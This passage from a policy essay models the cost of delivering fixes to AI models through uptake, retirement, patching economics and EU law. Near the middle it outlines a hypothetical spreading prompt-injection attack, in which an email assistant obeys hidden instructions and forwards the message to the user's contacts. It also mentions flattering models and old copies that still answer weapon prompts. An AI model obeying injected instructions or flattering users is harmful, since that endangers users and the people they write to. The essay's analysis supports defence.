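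$$C = D + n\,c + h\int_0^T N\,\bigl(1-U(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

D is what the developer spends on making and distributing the fix, and it may be all that a developer has in mind when calling a fix cheap. The owners of n deployments install the fix, at an average cost of c each. The last term is the harm done while deployments remain unprotected. It is the number of deployments still unprotected on each day after the fix becomes available, summed over those days and multiplied by h, the expected harm per unprotected deployment per day. Ten deployments that stay unprotected for three days add 30 deployment-days to that sum.

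### An invented example

Suppose a million deployments have the fault, the fix costs the developer $1 million, and each owner who has to act spends $50 on testing and installing it. A minor fault causes $0.01 of harm per deployment per day, and a serious one causes $1. These numbers are invented. For exponential uptake, the table uses Lohn and Jackson's baseline rate for ordinary software, β = 1/144 per day.

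| How the fix arrives | Unprotected deployment-days | Full cost, minor fault | Full cost, serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side change that covers everyone after one day | 1 million | $1.01 million | $2 million |
| Retirement after 60 days, with everyone waiting until the last day | 60 million | $51.6 million | $111 million |
| Exponential uptake | 144 million | $52.4 million | $195 million |
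| Retirement after 365 days, with everyone waiting until the last day | 365 million | $54.7 million | $416 million |
| Exponential uptake by 80%, none by the other 20%, after five years | 480 million | $45.8 million | $521 million |

With exponential uptake, the integral is N/β, or 144 million deployment-days. In the last row, the 80 per cent of deployments that eventually install the fix contribute 115 million deployment-days. The other 200,000 never install it and add 200,000 deployment-days every day, so the total depends on the period counted. After about three years and five months, it exceeds the total for the 365-day retirement.

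The developer spends $1 million in every row. For the serious fault, the full cost ranges from $2 million to more than $500 million, depending entirely on how the fix reaches people.

For the minor fault, users' work makes up most of the cost in every row except the first. The last row is the cheapest of the four that need users to act, because 200,000 owners have each saved $50 by ignoring the fix. That can be sensible, since an owner who spends $50 to prevent one cent of harm a day needs 5,000 days to recover the cost. With the serious fault, the owner recovers the $50 in 50 days.

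The value of h is the hardest to estimate. For instance, nobody has a reliable figure for the daily harm from a chatbot that flatters its users. But the number of deployment-days does not depend on h, so the formula is still useful for comparing ways of delivering a fix for the same fault.

The table's figures also hold only if a fix removes all the harm, which fixes to AI models rarely do. If a fix removes only a share e of the harm, U(t) in the formula becomes eU(t). A filter that covers everyone after one day but stops only 90 per cent of the harm leaves the equivalent of about 183 million deployment-days after five years, more than a complete fix with exponential uptake would leave. A provider that adds a quick filter therefore still has reason to correct the model, as OpenAI did after changing GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025.

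The retirement rows leave out the outages of customers who miss the deadline. If a day's outage costs k, shortening the notice period is worthwhile when h is greater than k, because it mostly trades days of exposure for days of outage. An online shop whose assistant earns $1,000 a day should get a long notice period for a fault that does a dollar of harm, but not for one that could kill someone.

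Finally, people keep finding faults. Lohn and Jackson fitted a curve to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They estimated the number of new discoveries in week t as

$$R(t) = 6\,t^{-0.4}$$

With these values, a programme would find about 97 vulnerabilities in its first year and another 55 in its second. The rate falls so slowly that the programme would still be finding vulnerabilities ten years later. The estimate is rough and describes ordinary software, but it explains why users have to keep testing and installing fixes. A developer can put several fixes into one release so that users test and install only once, but then the first fault stays unpatched while the developer works on the others.

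### Accidents, misuse and attacks that spread

The formula treats every unprotected deployment as equally harmful, whatever happens to the rest. This is a fair approximation for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, halving the number of applications that use it should roughly halve the number of people who receive that advice.

Even then, the average can be misleading. Suppose the fault does 100 times as much harm in 10,000 of the million deployments, such as those in clinics. Those deployments account for about half the total harm, so a fix that reaches all the others has 99 per cent uptake but prevents only about half the harm. This is a realistic worry, because hospital scanners running Windows XP were both hard to patch and important to patients.

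Deliberate misuse is different because the person who wants to exploit the fault can choose which copy to use. Suppose a prompt gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. At 99.9 per cent uptake, 1,000 of the million copies would still answer, and the person needs only one. If the provider has corrected the newest snapshot but still serves the old one, that person can request the old one by name. A filter in front of both snapshots would help. Anyone who has saved the old weights of an open-weight model can keep using them, since the developer cannot recall them.

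The harm one remaining copy adds depends on what other models are available. If another free model gives the same instructions, removing every faulty copy would accomplish little. If the faulty model is much more capable than the alternatives, the last copy may matter nearly as much as the first. Reducing the number of copies still deters people who won't try hard to find one.

Partial uptake also works better against attackers who make money from large numbers of victims. Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani (2006), in *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution*, modelled a hacker who can attack every vulnerable system at practically no extra cost after breaking into one. The hacker therefore tries harder when more systems are vulnerable. In the version of their model where every user gets the patch, the hacker's best level of effort is

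$$1 - \frac{2M}{1-x}$$

Here M measures how costly effort is, and x is the probability that the patch stops an attack. If M = 0.2, the attacker's effort is 0.6 with no patch, about 0.33 with a patch that stops 40 per cent of attacks, and zero with one that stops 60 per cent. The arithmetic would be the same if a perfect patch protected 60 per cent of machines at random. The exact threshold depends on equations chosen for convenience, but the reasoning is sound for attackers who care about profit. It offers little reassurance about an attacker who has one particular target, or one who wants to use a model as a tool and needs no victims' machines.

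Attacks that spread make each unprotected machine a danger to the others. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, represent this by letting the risk to each unpatched user rise in proportion to u, the unpatched share of the population. The probability that a spreading attack hits a given unpatched user is π_s u, where π_s is the probability that such an attack appears. The expected number of victims among N users is then

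$$N u \times \pi_s u = N \pi_s u^2$$

Because the unpatched share u is squared, halving it cuts the expected number of victims to a quarter. August and colleagues add a separate risk of targeted attacks, which does not depend on u.

Stopping a spreading attack may not require every machine to be patched. In the simplest epidemic models, if each infected machine would infect three others when none are patched, an outbreak dies out once more than two-thirds of machines have the patch. People who never patch then benefit from those who did. Uptake in 2017 was evidently too low to stop outbreaks this way. A month after WannaCry spread around the world, another attack, NotPetya, exploited the same Windows vulnerability. August and colleagues report that NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk between $200 million and $300 million and halted its operations at 76 port terminals.

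AI assistants that read and send email could spread an attack in a similar way. If an assistant follows instructions hidden in a message, an attacker can use them to make it forward the message to everyone in its user's address book, and the recipients' assistants may then read it. Someone whose assistant has been fixed is safe from this, but still benefits when other people's assistants are fixed.

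| Type of harm | Likely effect of cutting the unprotected share from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|
| Accidents | About half as much harm, if the deployments are similar |
| Misuse by someone who can choose a copy | Perhaps almost none |
| Attacks that spread | About a quarter as many victims in the model of August and colleagues, or no outbreak at all |

The formula also leaves out the harm that a fault does before a fix exists. If a fault goes unnoticed for 300 days and the developer needs 20 more to make a fix, a million deployments accumulate 320 million deployment-days before the rollout starts. If a server-side change then reaches everyone the next day, the rollout adds only one million more. Some harm also continues after the repair. When Equifax patched Struts in August 2017, the intruders already had the records of nearly 150 million people.

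### Who pays for a fix

The developer of a program usually bears D, and its customers bear the cost of installing the fix. Because D is largely a fixed cost, a firm with a large market has an incentive to release early and patch later. Yet *Sell First, Fix Later*, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, finds that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. An earlier version, from 2003, also finds that when two firms compete, the one offering more value enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, starts with more bugs, and makes up for them by investing more in patching.

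Customers' costs grow with every copy they patch. August and colleagues cite studies from 2003 to 2009 that put the standard patching process at around $1,000 per server, mostly for administrators' and developers' time. Those figures are old, and better tools have probably lowered the cost since. Even at a tenth of that price, patching a million servers would cost $100 million, which customers would pay rather than the vendor.

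Customers also risk installing a patch that does not work with their systems. August and colleagues describe QuadrigaCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $14 million because it had not tested a software update well enough to discover that the update was incompatible with how it transferred funds.

In the model of August and colleagues, a user compares the cost of patching, c_p, with their own expected loss from an attack. Users differ in v, the value they get from the software, and those who value it more also lose more when an attack succeeds. A user patches if

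$$c_p < (\pi_s \alpha_s u + \pi_i \alpha_i)\,v$$

The first term in the brackets is the risk from attacks that spread, and the second is the risk from attacks that do not depend on how many people have patched. The two α's set the size of the loss. The comparison leaves out the harm that this user's unpatched machine does to other people.

In an invented example, a network has 1,000 users, 200 of them unpatched. A spreading attack appears with probability 0.5, and each victim loses $10,000. An unpatched user has a one in ten chance overall of being a victim, for an expected loss of $1,000. If patching costs $1,200, this user will reasonably decide against it and save $200. But one more unpatched machine raises the expected loss of each other unpatched user by about $5, or roughly $1,000 altogether, so the group as a whole, including this user, is about $800 worse off.

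The gap can be much wider with AI models, because the people at risk often have no say in the decision. A company that builds a companionship app chooses when to replace the model, but the app's users are harmed if the model encourages a delusion. Someone may also use an old model to attack a person who has never used it. Unless customers, courts or regulators hold the company responsible for such harm, its own expected loss can be close to zero, leaving it no financial reason to spend even a small amount on migration.

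*Network Software Security and User Incentives*, by August and Tunca (2006), compares four ways of dealing with users who ignore the harm they do to others. Users can decide for themselves whether to patch, the vendor or government can require patching, the vendor can pay a rebate to those who patch, or the government can tax use of the software. For commercial software, August and Tunca find that a rebate works best when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high. If either is low, it is best to let users decide. For free software, a tax on use usually works best.

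In an earlier version of *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, which Tunca presented at a seminar, Tunca and August (2004) found that compulsory patching generally lowered both the vendor's profits and the benefit to society. Some people value the software too little to justify the work of patching it, and they stop using it if they have to patch. The earlier version also ranked taxes above rebates in general, so that ranking depends on details of the model. According to Government Technology, Tunca advised vendors to spend more on making patches reliable and easy to use.

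Retiring a hosted model is a form of compulsory patching, since customers must move to another model or go without one. Among the migrations in Kim's data that left a retired model and named a destination, only 8 per cent switched provider, and breakdowns did not make switching more likely. Kim concludes that a longer notice period would lose the provider few customers. The same finding means that a short notice period or a difficult migration would also lose it few customers, because most of those who absorb the work stay. But Kim could not see projects that their owners had abandoned, so some customers may have left without switching to another provider.

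August and colleagues propose that vendors charge less for software to customers who accept automatic patches and more to those who want to decide for themselves when to patch. The discount gives customers who would not otherwise patch a reason to let the vendor do it, while a bank that needs to test every change can pay to keep control. In their model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and raises the vendor's profit. It can also leave society worse off when automatic patching is very cheap, because the vendor then sets prices that reduce the number of people using the software.

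An AI provider could easily copy this by charging less for requests to an alias and more for requests to an old snapshot. The higher price would also reflect the expense of keeping old models in service. It would not stop misuse by people who can afford the old snapshot, and a customer on a small budget might accept automatic changes that its application cannot handle. For ordinary faults, this still seems better than letting everyone stay on an old model at the same price. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this, because they do not charge for continued use and often do not know who the users are.

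Another possibility is to make the developer pay for the losses. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* finds this often inefficient for software, because a liable vendor may raise its price to limit how many people use the product. It recommends that vendors share the cost of patching when there is a high risk of zero-day attacks, which exploit a fault before a patch exists, and it recommends security standards when that risk is low. Sharing this cost suits AI models in one respect, since the provider knows best what has changed between two versions and could supply tests that every customer would otherwise have to write.

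A vendor that runs the software for its customers already bears more of the cost of defects, as *Patching the Cloud* assumes. This gives the host of an AI model a stronger reason to fix faults that cause outages or complaints, but much less reason to fix faults that harm people who are not its customers.

Vendors can have a commercial reason to leave some copies vulnerable. Microsoft once checked whether a copy of Windows was genuine before letting its owner download updates. Rahman and colleagues find that withholding patches from pirates can make the legal version more attractive, but the unpatched copies also attract hackers who threaten paying customers. When the government does enough to prevent piracy, the vendor does best by releasing the patch to everyone.

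### Legal duties to supply updates

The law can move some of these costs onto the maker. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, does this for "products with digital elements", which broadly means hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and, as adopted, applies in stages:

- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.
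- From 11 December 2027, the rest of the duties apply, including those on security updates.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to address vulnerabilities without delay and to provide security updates, generally for free. Where applicable, products must install these updates automatically by default, though users can opt out. The support period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible.

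These rules address several reasons patches stay uninstalled. Automatic installation will probably help most, because it protects people who never read warnings. But the Act places its duties on those who make and sell products. It does not require computer owners to install anything, and it does not cover the cost of testing.

How the Act applies to AI models is less certain. It covers an AI program that a company sells for customers to run on their own computers, as it would any other software. It covers online services only when they support a product, for example when an app depends on its maker's servers to work. A chatbot's phone app could therefore bring the model behind it within the rules, while a model that other businesses reach only through an API probably remains outside them. The Act defines software as computer code, so lawyers could argue about whether a bare file of weights,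 which contains numbers, counts. Free and open-source software is exempt when nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so many models that individuals publish would probably be exempt.

The Act also concerns security, so a fault that lets an attacker take over an AI assistant through a hidden instruction could qualify as a vulnerability, but a tendency to flatter users would not, however much harm it did. A developer would also find it hard to separate a security fix from other changes in the same set of weights, so the exception for cases where separation is not technically feasible could matter a great deal.

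Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part the change affects. A company that sells a program containing a fine-tuned model could therefore have to provide updates itself. The duty then falls on the party that can rebuild the fine-tuned model, but that party may still depend on the base model's developer to tell it about a fault and make a correction.

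The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to model makers more directly. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk", mostly those trained with the most computing power, must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements would almost certainly require fixing some faults after release. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, however, the AI Act does not set a schedule for updates. It also does not say how a developer should correct weights that other people have downloaded.

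It applies to only some of those who modify models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most owners of derivatives do not take on a model provider's duties, though other parts of the Act may apply to the products they build, particularly in areas it classes as high-risk. Neither law imposes a general duty to replace an old copy of a model with a corrected one.

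### Central fixes, coding tools and a delayed release

The argument that late fixes are expensive is weakest for the most widely used apps. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o's sycophancy for ChatGPT's users without the users having to do anything. For faults like this, the first row of the cost table is roughly right, and the claim that a developer can correct a mistake cheaply is true.

A small remainder can still account for most of the exposure. Suppose that 90 per cent of a million deployments get a fix after one day and the other 10 per cent pin an old snapshot that the provider retires after a year. The first group accumulates 0.9 million deployment-days of exposure and the second 36.5 million, or about 98 per cent of the total. A provider that looked only at first-day uptake would miss this. If the fault mainly causes accidents, the fix could still have prevented most of the harm, because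 without it all million deployments would have had the fault for the whole year. But if the fault enables misuse, the deployments still on the old snapshot may be all that an attacker needs.

AI coding tools, which programmers increasingly use, may also reduce the work of installing a fix. In Kim's study, 43 per cent of the matched commits carried a label naming an AI coding assistant as co-author. Kim does not interpret this figure. It shows that programmers used the tools in many migrations, but not that the tools made those migrations less work or led to them happening earlier.

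Writing the code seldom delayed programmers, though, and having an abstraction layer, software that sits between an application and its models and makes the models easier to swap, did not help much. About 3 per cent of migrations were in programs that already had one. Before correction for false matches, 70 per cent of these migrations were late, compared with 72 per cent in other programs.

Coding tools could help more with the work that programmers now skip. Only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before. An AI agent could watch for retirement notices, try the new model on saved examples and report any differences before the deadline. It could also do much of the work of rebuilding fine-tuned applications, which need the largest changes. Kim suggests a simpler automatic check that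 would compare the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and raise an error before the shutdown date. Any of these would have to start automatically, since owners who migrate late are often not paying attention.

The same progress also helps attackers. Lohn and Jackson conclude that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, although installing patches faster could matter more than either. They also warn that better tools for finding vulnerabilities could keep uncovering large numbers of new ones. If so, each fix would become easier to install but there would be more of them, so the total burden on users could rise or fall.

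OpenAI acted as though it could not rely on later fixes when it prepared to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman announced a delay so that the company could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that OpenAI could not pull the weights back once they were out. The company released the models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August.

Before the release, OpenAI also tested what a malicious user might do with the weights by fine-tuning the larger model to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that even this version did not reach the capability level it classes as high risk. A test like this makes sense only if the developer expects some people to remove the safeguards and knows it will not be able to respond by changing a filter or closing an account.

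The delay is limited evidence. It lasted less than a month, and OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer, so safety may not have been the only reason. A developer's caution also doesn't prove that later fixes would have failed. But waiting put OpenAI at a disadvantage against other makers of open-weight models, and Altman's stated reason for the delay applied specifically to weights that anyone could download. OpenAI did not claim that it could release the model first and fix the copies afterwards.
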